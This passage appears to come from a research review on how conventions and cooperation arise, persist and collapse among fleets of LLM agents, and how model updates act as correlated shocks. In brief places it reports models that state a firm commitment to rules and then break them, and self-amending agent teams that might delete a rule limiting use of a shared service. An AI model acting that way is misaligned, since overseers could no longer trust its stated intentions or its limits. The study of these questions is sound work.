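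Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the effect of size by analogy with genetic drift. A few accidental choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group the accidents average out, so even a weak bias decides it. When GPT-4o agents had to name something "dog" or "cat", the winning name varied from run to run in groups of eight, whereas groups of 800 consistently settled on "cat". Similarly, in the copying models, the odds between two conventions become more extreme as the fleet grows.

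For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. If x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents whose memory changes, and the double sum adds those who arrive at k. A convention is a state in which everyone remembers only one word.

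The researchers then checked whether small disturbances to each convention grow or die out. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word is stable or both words are. If both are stable, a population that starts with empty memories settles on the favoured word, but one that already uses the other word can keep it. There were a few exceptions, such as large Llama populations, which never agreed on "old" or "young" and kept using both.

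### Does a predictable outcome count as a norm?

Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that some of these agreements are not norms. They propose three tests for a norm: the agents' behaviour must become more uniform, the agents must maintain that uniformity by rewarding or punishing one another, and repeated runs under similar conditions must settle on different patterns. The ten-letter game passes all three, though it passes the third only weakly because some letters win much more often than others. The large populations that always end on the same word fail the third test. Anagnou and Salge call their agreement "social scaffolding", even if the other word would be stable once a population used it.

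The looser definition of a convention requires only that another pattern could sustain itself. This definition is more useful for predicting whether a deployed fleet will keep its convention, because such a fleet does not start from empty memories. The two definitions give the same result when only one word is stable. The fleet then has no rival convention to move to, so its agreement is weak evidence of how agents would choose between conventions.

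### What speeds up or delays agreement

Flint and colleagues found that in medium-sized populations where any two agents can meet, the typical time to agreement grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. This time levels off once the population is large enough that every run ends on the same word.

Agreement usually takes longer if agents have few partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed up to 100,000 agents with the extracted response rules on different networks. When each QwQ agent had four fixed partners, agreement took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as in a well-mixed population, depending on the word pair. With 16 partners, it took at most 1.8 times as long. But fixed partners can also make agreement possible. The Llama populations that never agreed on "old" or "young" when well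 mixed always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners.

A longer memory can slow or speed up the formation of a convention, depending on the network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents on networks where each had three neighbours. On networks with few separate clusters, populations took about 52 interactions per agent to settle with a memory of two interactions and 77 with a memory of ten. On more clustered or centralised networks, the longer memory cut the time from 116 interactions per agent to 24, but these populations often settled with several names still in use. The longer memory made clustered groups settle sooner on their own local names. It also preserved outdated experiences, and the final share of interactions in which partners matched fell from 99.6 to 85.2 per cent on the less clustered networks and from 94.2 to 89.1 per cent on the more clustered or centralised ones.

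In nearly all of these experiments, agents needed between a handful and a few hundred interactions to settle on a convention. Assistants that deal with one another many times a day would therefore normally settle on one long before their next update.

### How many dissenters it takes

To measure critical mass, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one name and then added committed agents that always used the other. Critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that made the rest switch, within 30 population rounds for most models.

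It helps to know what simple best responses would predict. Suppose that each ordinary agent picks whichever name most of its last five partners used. Let c be the share of committed agents and s the share of all choices that go to the new name. In a steady state,

s = c + (1 − c)f(s),

where f(s) = 10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵ is the chance that at least three of five partners used the new name. If c is below about 17 per cent, this equation has a solution with a small s, and the dissent stays contained. Above that, the only solution is s = 1, and everyone switches. The critical mass is far below one half because committed agents never give in. Now and then an ordinary agent meets three of them in five interactions, switches, and helps to convert others.

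The share of committed dissenters needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, even though the payoffs were the same in every case. At the lower end, a single committed agent was enough to convert a population of 48. With Llama 3.1, the population drifted from one of the two names to the other without any dissenters. In each model, the name that usually won from a blank start also took more dissenters to overturn. Experiments with people have found a critical mass of about 25 per cent.

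Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for only seven of the benchmark's twelve models. Two populations switched convention with 20 per cent committed agents, and five needed 30 or 40 per cent. In two others the convention survived 40 per cent, the highest share tested, and two more formed no convention. The twelfth model did not take part in this test. Critical mass also depends on the prompt, and small changes to it could matter as much as the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf presented the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 populations that formed a convention fell from 90 per cent to zero.

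Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents and defined critical mass as the share of committed dissenters at which half the runs switched conventions. The table gives medians across the word pairs, excluding conventions that collapsed without any dissenters. The favoured word is the one that a well-mixed population settles on when it starts with no convention.

| Model | Favoured word, well mixed | Favoured word, four partners each | Other word, well mixed | Other word, four partners each |
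|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

For most models, though not Llama, tests in a well-mixed population overstate how robust a convention would be on a network. Results also varied widely around the medians, and some conventions on networks lasted until at least 95 per cent of the agents were committed to the alternative.

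The number of dissenters needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on their position in the network. On the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five partners, while a few had up to 100. The median critical mass there was 3 per cent when the dissenters occupied the best-connected positions (the hubs), 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest partners.

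A rough calculation suggests that these three figures reflect the same threshold. In the simulation every link is equally active, so an agent with twice as many partners takes part in twice as many interactions. The average agent has 8.64 partners. The best-connected 2.5 per cent have about 55 each, so they account for 2.5 × 55/8.64, or about 16 per cent, of all participation. The least-connected 35 per cent have about four each, which also comes to roughly 16 per cent. In all three cases, an ordinary agent meets a committed one in about one interaction out of six. If this carries over to a shared service, an operator should measure the share of interactions that involve dissenting assistants, as well as the number of those assistants.

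### Mutation without updates

Experimenters add committed agents deliberately, but ordinary agents also depart from a convention occasionally. In Ashery and colleagues' data, a Llama agent that remembers two matches on M still picks Q about 0.1 per cent of the time, while one that remembers two matches on Q picks M about 1.1 per cent of the time. These departures count as mutations in the theory, but their rate depends on the current convention, whereas the simplest models assume the same rate for every convention. If 100 agents each made 100 choices a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce ten mutations a day even if no agent were updated. Most would have no lasting effect, because a partner who remembers five interactions would remember four normal choices alongside the stray one.

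*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured such departures in a different version of the game, which has no payoffs. Each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and the listener answers yes or no when asked whether to add it. After a yes, both agents delete every other word from their lists. After a no, the listener adds the word if it is new. The expected response is to say yes only to words already on the list.

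π is the chance that an agent says yes to a word on the list, and φ is the chance that it says yes to a word that is not. Perfect agents would have π = 1 and φ = 0. Mistral 7B came close at every temperature, apart from some early mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly perfect on listed words at a temperature of 0.05, but at 2.0 its π fell to 0.55, and at first it accepted up to half of the unlisted words. Phi-3 14B hardly ever accepted an unlisted word, but its π was only 0.75 at the lowest temperature and 0.30 at the highest.

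Noise of this kind can in principle prevent a convention from forming. With two words, let u be the difference between the shares of agents that hold only the first and only the second, and let z be the share that hold both. In a very large population,

du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u,

so one word pulls ahead only if 3π − 2φ is greater than 1. Phi-3 at the highest temperature falls just short, with 3 × 0.30 = 0.9. Populations of 150 agents still reached agreement at that setting, probably because chance helps in small groups.

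These rates measure more than noise. An agent that already has a word might sensibly answer no when asked whether to add it, and De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that wording the question differently could change the rates. A temperature of 2.0 is also much higher than the 0.5 that Flint and colleagues used to imitate deployed models.

### Coordination without temptation

In the naming game, an agent that breaks the convention loses points, and so does its partner. No agent can gain by making another lose, and every name earns the same points once everyone uses it. The game therefore tests whether agents can coordinate, but it has no cooperative convention for them to keep or lose.

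In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, whether a model formed naming conventions was a poor guide to whether it cooperated in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Populations of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B always formed a convention, and both had a critical mass of 30 per cent, but Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Qwen3-8B always did. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 94 per cent of rounds but formed no naming convention under the standard prompt.

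Critical masses from the naming game do not apply to Share-or-Guard either. At x = 3, an agent does better by sharing only if more than two thirds of its partners share. If it best-responds to its last five partners, it guards if at least two of them guarded. With this rule, the steady-state equation gives a critical mass of about 3 per cent for committed Guards in a sharing fleet and about 40 per cent for committed Sharers in a guarding fleet. In the naming game, the critical mass is 17 per cent in either direction.

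## Does an updated agent keep to the old convention?

The experiments on critical mass kept each agent's model fixed. When an operator updates an agent in a fleet that has settled on a convention, the agent's next choices depend on what it still remembers and how the new model responds to those memories.

### Three kinds of updated agent

Suppose one assistant in a fleet of Sharers gets a new model. If the assistant keeps its memory, and the new model responds to that memory as the old one did, the assistant continues to share. Its strategy has not changed, so the update is not a mutation.

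If the assistant loses its memory, it must guess at first. It may guard a few times, but its partners all share, so its new memory soon leads it to share again. This is close to a textbook mutation, such as the arrival of a newcomer who does not know the history. In the naming game, the lapse would be very short. Going by the probabilities that Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 70B, an agent that joins a population using the name M with an empty memory picks M about half the time on its first choice and about 97 per cent of the time on its second.

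The new model may also have a different response rule. The assistant might then keep guarding after seeing evidence that would have led the old model to share. The theory's mutation rate does not cover this kind of update.

An operator can check whether the response rule has changed by giving the old and updated models the same records of past dealings and comparing their choices. Some of the records should include many Guards, because models with different rules can behave identically while everyone shares.

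### A higher threshold for sharing

At x = 3, sharing has the higher payoff when more than two thirds of the others share, and the old model shares only in that case. Suppose that the new model shares only when it expects at least 80 per cent of the others to share, and that all agents know the current state. The table shows the convention that 100 agents reach from three starting points.

| Sharers at the start | Old model in every agent | New model in one agent | New model in every agent |
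|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All share | All share | All share |
| 85 | All share | All share | All share |
| 75 | All share | All share, after the updated agent has guarded for a while | All guard |

With 75 Sharers, sharing earns about 3 and guarding about 2.75. Agents with the new model guard anyway, and the fleet ends up with everyone guarding and earning 2 each. A single updated agent does no lasting harm because the other 99 return to sharing, which raises the proportion of Sharers above the threshold.

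If operators update a fully sharing fleet one agent at a time, no agent's behaviour changes at any point. But once every agent has the new model, the basin of sharing begins at about 80 Sharers instead of 67, so 21 simultaneous mutations can end sharing, where it used to take 34. If each agent guards by mistake in 10 per cent of weeks and corrects itself by the next, sharing lasts an average of about 24 years before it collapses, down from about 270 million years.

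The new rule can also change which convention rare mutations select. At x = 1, mutations select sharing when agents best-respond, since it takes 61 mutations to end sharing and 41 to restore it. With the 80 per cent rule, the numbers are 21 and about 81, so guarding becomes stochastically stable although the payoffs are unchanged. If every agent instead ran a more trusting model that shared whenever it expected at least 40 per cent Sharers, mutations would select sharing even at x = 3. But such agents would earn less than Guards in a fleet where half the agents share, so their users might switch to something else.

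### Do successive models play alike?

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared newer models with older ones from the same companies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and then turned them into program code. For each match, an agent drew a strategy at random from the set for its attitude. Populations of 12 agents evolved by a Moran process until all had the same attitude. Some populations began with four agents of each attitude, others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents.

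The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. If payoffs made no difference, this would be 33 per cent from the even start and 67 per cent from the aggressive majority.

| How the model was prompted, and starting mix | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, even start | 4 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Direct request, aggressive majority | 36 | 12 | 66 | 22 |
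| Game disguised as a real-world scenario, even start | 14 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Game disguised as a real-world scenario, aggressive majority | 41 | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| Strategy revised after self-criticism, even start | 16 | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| Strategy revised after self-criticism, aggressive majority | 50 | 59 | 49 | 28 |

The two Claude models are almost indistinguishable when the prompt is a direct request and the population starts evenly split. They differ much more when aggressive agents start in the majority, because the newer model's strategies resist them better. A test from one starting point can therefore miss a difference that appears from another, as in the threshold example. The direction of the change also depends on the prompt, since the newer Claude does slightly worse than the older one when prompted to revise its strategies.

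The figures for the older models come from an earlier study by Willis and others, which probably ran only 100 simulations per condition, so differences of less than about ten points may be noise. The pairs are also not consecutive versions. Anthropic released several Sonnet models between these two, and GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model, unlike GPT-4o. Every population used strategies from a single model, so the study compares all-old populations with all-new ones and does not show how a new model behaves among old ones.

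Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's provider predicted the outcome better than its generation did. But the two Google models in the study differed widely from each other, so the provider is a rough guide at best. A model can also be updated without a change of name. Kang and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found substantial changes in behaviour between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

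### Cooperation that does not depend on others

A convention persists because its members respond to one another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial models do this. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends below the target of 120 units, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The group does best by reaching the target exactly if p is above one half, and by contributing nothing if p is lower.

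In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk level. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only cost them money. When asked separately which strategy paid more, three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. Strong risk aversion could explain the steady contributions at positive risk, but not the contributions at zero risk.

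The researchers also placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, which no model consistently did. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the equal share happened to be the best response.

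The models responded to their partners in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units among its own copies, but an average of 8.5 alongside partners who gave nothing and 4.5 alongside partners who always gave 4. Qwen3-235B contributed about 18 units among its own copies, but about 30 alongside partners who gave nothing and 20 alongside partners who always gave 4. If an operator replaced one of these models with the other, the fleet would therefore react differently to the same Guards.

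An agent that shares regardless of what the others do resembles the committed agents in the critical-mass experiments, and it supports sharing as long as it remains in the group. But if every agent in a fleet shares by default, there may be no convention to draw an updated agent back to sharing. If the new model has a different default, the agent could behave differently from then on.

Huynh and colleagues also found that groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the group ends 2 units short if the other agents contribute exactly their share. An operator who compared the two models over the first nine rounds would have seen hardly any difference. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents could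 make up for the missing contribution because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary.

### What newcomers inherit

Many newcomers arrive with some information about how earlier agents behaved. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) simulated such newcomers as an idealised model of how companies release new versions. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up part of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had treated others. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The simulation ran for ten generations.

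Inheriting successful strategies did not guarantee cooperation. Donations tended to rise over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fall among GPT-4o agents, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend. In each model's best run, the average share donated grew by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and shrank by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. Claude agents started out more generous, and the more generous among them were more likely to survive. Results for Claude and Gemini varied considerably between runs.

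New agents always used the same model as the survivors, so the experiment tests turnover without a change of model. It also replaced half the population at once, far more than the rare-mutation theorems allow. Newly written strategies may lean towards more or less generosity regardless of which agents survive, and the design cannot separate this bias from the effect of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem, which Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, and therefore adds a condition without selection.

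OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative of these three models, but its later GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. The games differ, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a company's next model will show the same social behaviour as its last.

Psychologists have studied turnover in groups of people since the 1960s. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used a visual illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Confederates of the experimenters gave exaggerated estimates of the movement, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then gradually replaced the confederates, and later the participants, with new people. The exaggeration outlasted the last confederate by several replacements but eventually disappeared. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, a 1976 follow-up,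 describes the decline towards people's natural estimates as sharp in all the experimental conditions. In an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, groups passed on an effective strategy for several generations but soon abandoned a more complicated alternative.

Participants gained no payoff from matching one another's exaggerated estimates, and each newcomer could shift the estimates a little. Such drift is less likely when the choice is between sharing and guarding, because a newcomer who guards among Sharers does worse and has a reason to switch. But some conventions among assistants are matters of degree, such as how long to wait before retrying a request. If each new model waits slightly less than the agents around it, the usual wait could shrink gradually over many updates.

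*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that populations tend to maintain established norms and that newcomers adopt them by observing which behaviour others reward or punish. But anonymous assistants on a shared service would have few rewards or punishments to observe.

### Conventions kept in prompts and memory

A fleet can also store its convention as text. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them, and the system broadcasts the winning norm to every agent. An updated agent that receives this text does not have to discover the convention by trial and error, but how it applies the text still depends on its new model.

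Kang and colleagues gave three models the same description of an assistant that follows rules under pressure, together with memories of three occasions when it had done so. The text raised Gemma 4's rate of compliance by 5.8 percentage points, to 97.1 per cent, but had no clear effect on GLM-5.3-Flash or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Adding a note that the agent's identity had stayed the same although the underlying system had changed also made no clear difference. All three models stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs in which they then broke them, so asking an updated agent about its intentions is a poor test of whether it will comply.

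Models with the same text differed by at most 3.3 points. A shift of that size would hardly matter in a fleet well inside the basin of sharing, but it could near the boundary or if many small departures coincided.

A new model that inherits its predecessor's memory can also pick up its habits. In Choi and colleagues' shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally checked its work more often than the smaller one. After inheriting the smaller model's full history, it checked almost as rarely as the smaller model had. Summarising the history before handing it over weakened such effects. A new model given a full record of sharing might therefore imitate it and go on sharing, even if its own response rule would favour guarding. That could hide the changed rule until the new model's own choices fill more of the record. The agents in these tasks worked alone, so whether conventions carry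 over in this way remains to be tested.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) studied a setting closer to that of a fleet, because it transplanted stored state between agents in a running world. An agent's topics and style followed the transplanted state, while whom it reached depended on the platform. The results cover only six transplants, from two pairs of agents, and concern style and contacts more than cooperation.

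The format of the memory matters too. Goyal and Ray had two models answer questions from records that either model had written. When each fact had a fixed format, changing the writer made almost no difference to accuracy. With free-form notes, Qwen's accuracy fell by 13.3 points when it used Llama's notes instead of its own, while Llama's rose by 9.9 points with Qwen's. Most errors arose because the notes had left out or damaged information. For a convention with a threshold, a note that "most partners share" is too vague, since it fits both 70 and 90 per cent. A count of past choices would let the new model apply its rule to the same evidence as the old one.

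### Updates that rewrite the text or the tools

Some agents now revise their own prompts, memories and tools without changing the underlying model. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tracked one such agent on 80 tasks. It solved 34 at the start and 43 at the end, but only 6 after the fourth of five rounds of revision, because a rewrite had broken the way it constructed messages. The final version solved 13 tasks that the original had failed, but failed 4 that the original had solved. Revisions made for one model could also harm another. A set-up developed with GPT-5.4 raised that model's success rate on similar tasks by 5.5 points but lowered GLM's by 7.3.

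In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026), teams of agents can also amend their shared rules, which are written in a constitution. The old and revised teams then attempt the same 20 problems, and the system reverses the changes only if the revised team does clearly worse, for example by solving 8 or fewer when the old team solves 10. A revision that lowers the true success rate from 50 to 45 per cent would therefore survive about 59 per cent of the time. The check also measures only the team's own success. If an amendment deleted a rule limiting use of a busy service, the team might solve just as many problems while leaving less capacity for everyone else.

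A temporary fault can permanently change a convention. Suppose a rewrite removes the instruction to share from 40 of 100 assistants at x = 3, and they start guarding. With only 60 Sharers left, the others do better by guarding too. If the operator restores the old text after the whole fleet has switched, those 40 assistants share again, but that is 27 fewer than the 67 Sharers needed for the fleet to return to sharing.

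## What happens when one update changes many agents at once?

The 40 assistants that lost their instruction to share all changed at once. If each had a small chance of changing independently in any given week, so many would almost never change together. The theorems rely on simultaneous changes being that unlikely, but even a rare update can change many agents at once.

### How often models change

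Operators have to replace a model when its developer withdraws it, and they may replace it earlier when a better one comes out. Withdrawals are infrequent. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 became unavailable on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months by the same measure. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Some older models have lasted longer, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that is scheduled to remain available until January 2027.

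New models arrive much more often. Anthropic's list gives no release dates, but the company promises to keep each current model available until at least a certain day, which appears to be a year after release. If so, it released five Opus models between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart, and had twelve release dates across all its model lines from February to November, about one every three and a half weeks. OpenAI's intervals are similar. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol to 17 November, seven weeks later.

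In most of the experiments with language models, agents settled on a convention within a few hundred interactions. At 100 interactions a day, that takes a few days, so even an operator who adopts every new Opus model leaves plenty of time between updates. At ten a day, it can take a month, which leaves little time to spare if updates are six weeks apart.

Users who copy one another's set-ups may adapt more slowly than the agents themselves. Suppose that users compare results once a month, each agent gets a new model every two months, and one update in ten changes the agent's strategy. Each agent then mutates once in every 20 reviews, a rate of 5 per cent, but for a fleet of 100 the rare-mutation approximation needs a rate well below 0.2 per cent. Whether updates are rare therefore depends on whether the adaptation between them is by the agents or by their users.

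### The same mutation rate with and without correlation

Suppose a fleet of 100 Sharers runs on a single model, with x = 3. In one scenario, each agent has a 1 per cent chance each week of turning into a Guard, independently of the others. In another, there is a 1 per cent chance each week of a common update, which changes many agents at once because they share a model. This update turns all 100 into Guards. Each agent faces the same risk in both scenarios, and on average one agent turns per week.

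If agents change independently, the chance that exactly 34 turn in the same week, which is enough to end sharing, is about 3 × 10⁻⁴². With the common update, the chance that at least 34 turn is 1 per cent. An operator who knew only how often the average agent changes its strategy could not tell a fleet that will practically never collapse from one that will last about two years.

Agents on the same model have different memories and instructions, so an update may change the behavior of only some of them. If each of the 100 agents has the same probability of changing after an update, independently of the others, the outcome depends sharply on that probability.

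| Chance that the update turns a given agent | Chance that at least 34 of the 100 agents turn |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.07% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 40% | 91% |

A pre-release test that put this probability at "20 to 40 per cent" would therefore leave the fate of the convention almost entirely open.

### A model's share of the fleet

Most fleets contain more than one model. Let m be the share of agents that run on the updated model, and suppose that everyone shares until the update turns all of these agents into Guards. A share 1 − m still shares. Sharing has the higher payoff only above the threshold 2/(6 − x), so the convention collapses if

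1 − m < 2/(6 − x), which rearranges to m > (4 − x)/(6 − x).

In a fleet where everyone guards, an update that turns the same agents into Sharers restores sharing if m > 2/(6 − x). At x = 3, a single update can end sharing if the model runs more than 1/3 of the fleet, but can restore it only if the model runs more than 2/3. At x = 1, the thresholds are 3/5 for ending sharing and 2/5 for restoring it. The two thresholds add up to 1, so anything that makes sharing easier to end makes it harder to restore.

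At x = 3, updating a model that runs half the agents can therefore be enough to destroy cooperation but not to restore it. If the developer notices the damage and releases a corrected version after every agent has switched to guarding, only half of them start sharing again, and they soon go back to guarding.

When the agents run on several models, the important number is how many models have to change together. The next table shows how many updates are needed in a fleet of 100 agents, assuming that each update switches every agent running the updated model.

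| Agents on each model | End sharing, x = 3 | Restore sharing, x = 3 | End sharing, x = 1 | Restore sharing, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on each of 100 models | 34 | 67 | 61 | 41 |
| 10 on each of ten models | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 45, 35 and 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 and 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row reproduces the counts for independent mutation. In the third row, the theory still selects guarding at x = 3 and sharing at x = 1, but the waits between changes of convention are far shorter. Suppose that each of the three models has a 1 per cent chance per week of an update that switches its agents to the other convention, and that the agents switch back by the next week unless the fleet has tipped. At x = 3, such an update to either of the two larger models ends sharing, so sharing lasts about 50 weeks on average. Restoring it takes such an update to both in the same week, which happens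 about once in 10,000 weeks, or roughly 190 years. With independent mutation at the same rate, sharing would have lasted more than 10⁴¹ weeks.

In the last row, one update to the larger model changes enough agents to move the fleet out of either convention's basin of attraction, at either temptation. Risk dominance therefore has no influence, and the theory no longer favours either convention. If updates that create Guards are as likely as updates that create Sharers, the fleet spends half its time sharing in the long run, even at x = 3, where rare independent mutations select guarding.

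Retirements can also move agents from several models onto one. OpenAI will shut down six models on 11 December 2026, and it recommends the same replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, for four of them (GPT-5, GPT-5 pro, o3 and o3-pro). If each of the four had 20 agents in a fleet of 100, no single model could end sharing at x = 3. But if all the operators follow the recommendation on the last day, 80 agents will switch to the new model at once, and every later update to it will affect all 80. Customising a model with further training does not avoid the common date, because fine-tuned versions follow the same shutdown schedule as the models they are based on.

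Many users, however, switch to another model before their old one is retired. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would drop GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, only 0.1 per cent of daily users still relied on it, according to Techdigest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026). The date a model is retired may therefore matter less than the date its successor becomes the default.

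### How concentrated is model use?

The share that matters is a model's share of the agents that deal with one another, and public data measure it only indirectly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, from chat assistants that can use tools to systems that automate office work. Nearly all relied on three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini). If every agent in a fleet used one of three families, at least one family would account for a third or more of the agents, which is about the critical share at x = 3.

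But agents in the same family may run on different models, some older and some smaller, and their operators may switch models on different days. The index also counts products rather than copies in use, so one of the 30 products could account for most of the agents on a given service.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, suggest more variety. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) and found substantial use of open-weight models, which anyone can download. By June 2026 such models accounted for 69.1 per cent of classifiable volume, according to the investor Tunguz, and the most popular open model kept changing. Developers who use a marketplace of models are probably more willing to switch than most, so these figures may understate concentration elsewhere.

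Agents that run on open-weight models are also less tied to the developer's release schedule. An operator who has downloaded the weights can keep using them after the developer releases a newer model, although one who rents the model from a hosting company still depends on that company's schedule.

The provider of the shared service would be best placed to measure model shares, but it may lack the information. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. A provider that can't tell agents from people is unlikely to know which model an agent runs on. If it did know, it should weight each model by its share of interactions.

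### Theories of aggregate shocks

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied shocks that affect many players at once. *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks* (Fudenberg and Harris, 1992) adds random, population-wide payoff shocks to the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the average.

Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, extended the model to more players and strategies and explained why it needs two kinds of disturbance. When newcomers choose strategies independently, their choices average out in a large population and leave only a steady drift. If each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of changing each week, the share that changes typically varies by about one percentage point from week to week. With 10,000 agents, it varies by only a tenth of a point. A shock that affects every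 user of a strategy in the same way does not average out, so it stays the same size however many agents there are.

For Share-or-Guard, one version of Cabrales's equation, without mutation, reduces to

dp = p(1 − p)[((6 − x)p − 2)dt + σ dW],

where p is the share of Sharers. The term (6 − x)p − 2 is the payoff advantage of sharing, which is positive above the familiar threshold. dW is a random push with an average of zero, and σ determines its size. The factor p(1 − p) makes change slow when one strategy is rare, because few agents are left to copy it or to be converted.

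Without mutation, the random shocks do not select a convention for the long run. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* proves that in a coordination game the population almost certainly settles on one equilibrium. With mutation, it can keep moving between equilibria. Fudenberg and Harris showed that as both the mutation rate and the size of the shocks go to zero, the population spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant convention. So in two-strategy games, small common shocks select the same convention as the independent mutations of Mailath and colleagues.

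But Fudenberg and Harris's result fails under some changes to the underlying dynamics, and Cabrales found that the two approaches can select different conventions in games with more strategies or players. In one example, independent mutations select a convention that is worse for everyone, while aggregate shocks select the better one if the game has enough players.

Common shocks do not preserve cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, though. Cabrales proved that if the shocks are not too large, strategies that always earn less than some alternative become rare in the long run, and sharing is such a strategy at x = 5. The limit on shock size is necessary because, as *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014) points out, a strategy that is best on average dies out in Fudenberg and Harris's model if its payoff is noisy enough. The same strategy can survive in a model where agents imitate one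 another.

*The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (2009) objects that such shocks are hardly relevant in games with a finite number of players, because these games have no populations for the shocks to act on. The objection is weaker for a fleet of AI agents, because the agents running on the same model form such a population.

A more serious problem is that these theories describe a different kind of event. Their shocks change what a strategy earns, and the population then responds gradually. The theories would fit quite well if a provider raised the price of failed retries for everyone. A model update leaves the payoffs unchanged and switches many agents at once. In the theory, a population moving between two conventions has to pass through every mix of them, so small shocks can push it out of a wide basin of attraction only if a long run of them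 happens to push the same way. An update can move the population past the whole basin in one step, so the share of the fleet running the updated model is a better guide to the update's effect than the limit of vanishing shocks.

### Surviving a finite number of updates

Operators need to know whether a convention will survive the next few years of updates, and they cannot learn this from a long-run distribution. If each update ends sharing with probability c, independently of the others, sharing survives n updates with probability (1 − c)ⁿ.

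| Chance of collapse per update | Survives 10 updates | Survives 50 updates | Survives 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

If each update has a 2 per cent chance of ending a convention, the convention has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 updates. Fifty updates take about eight years at the recent pace of Opus releases, or three and a half years if every release date across Anthropic's model lines counts.

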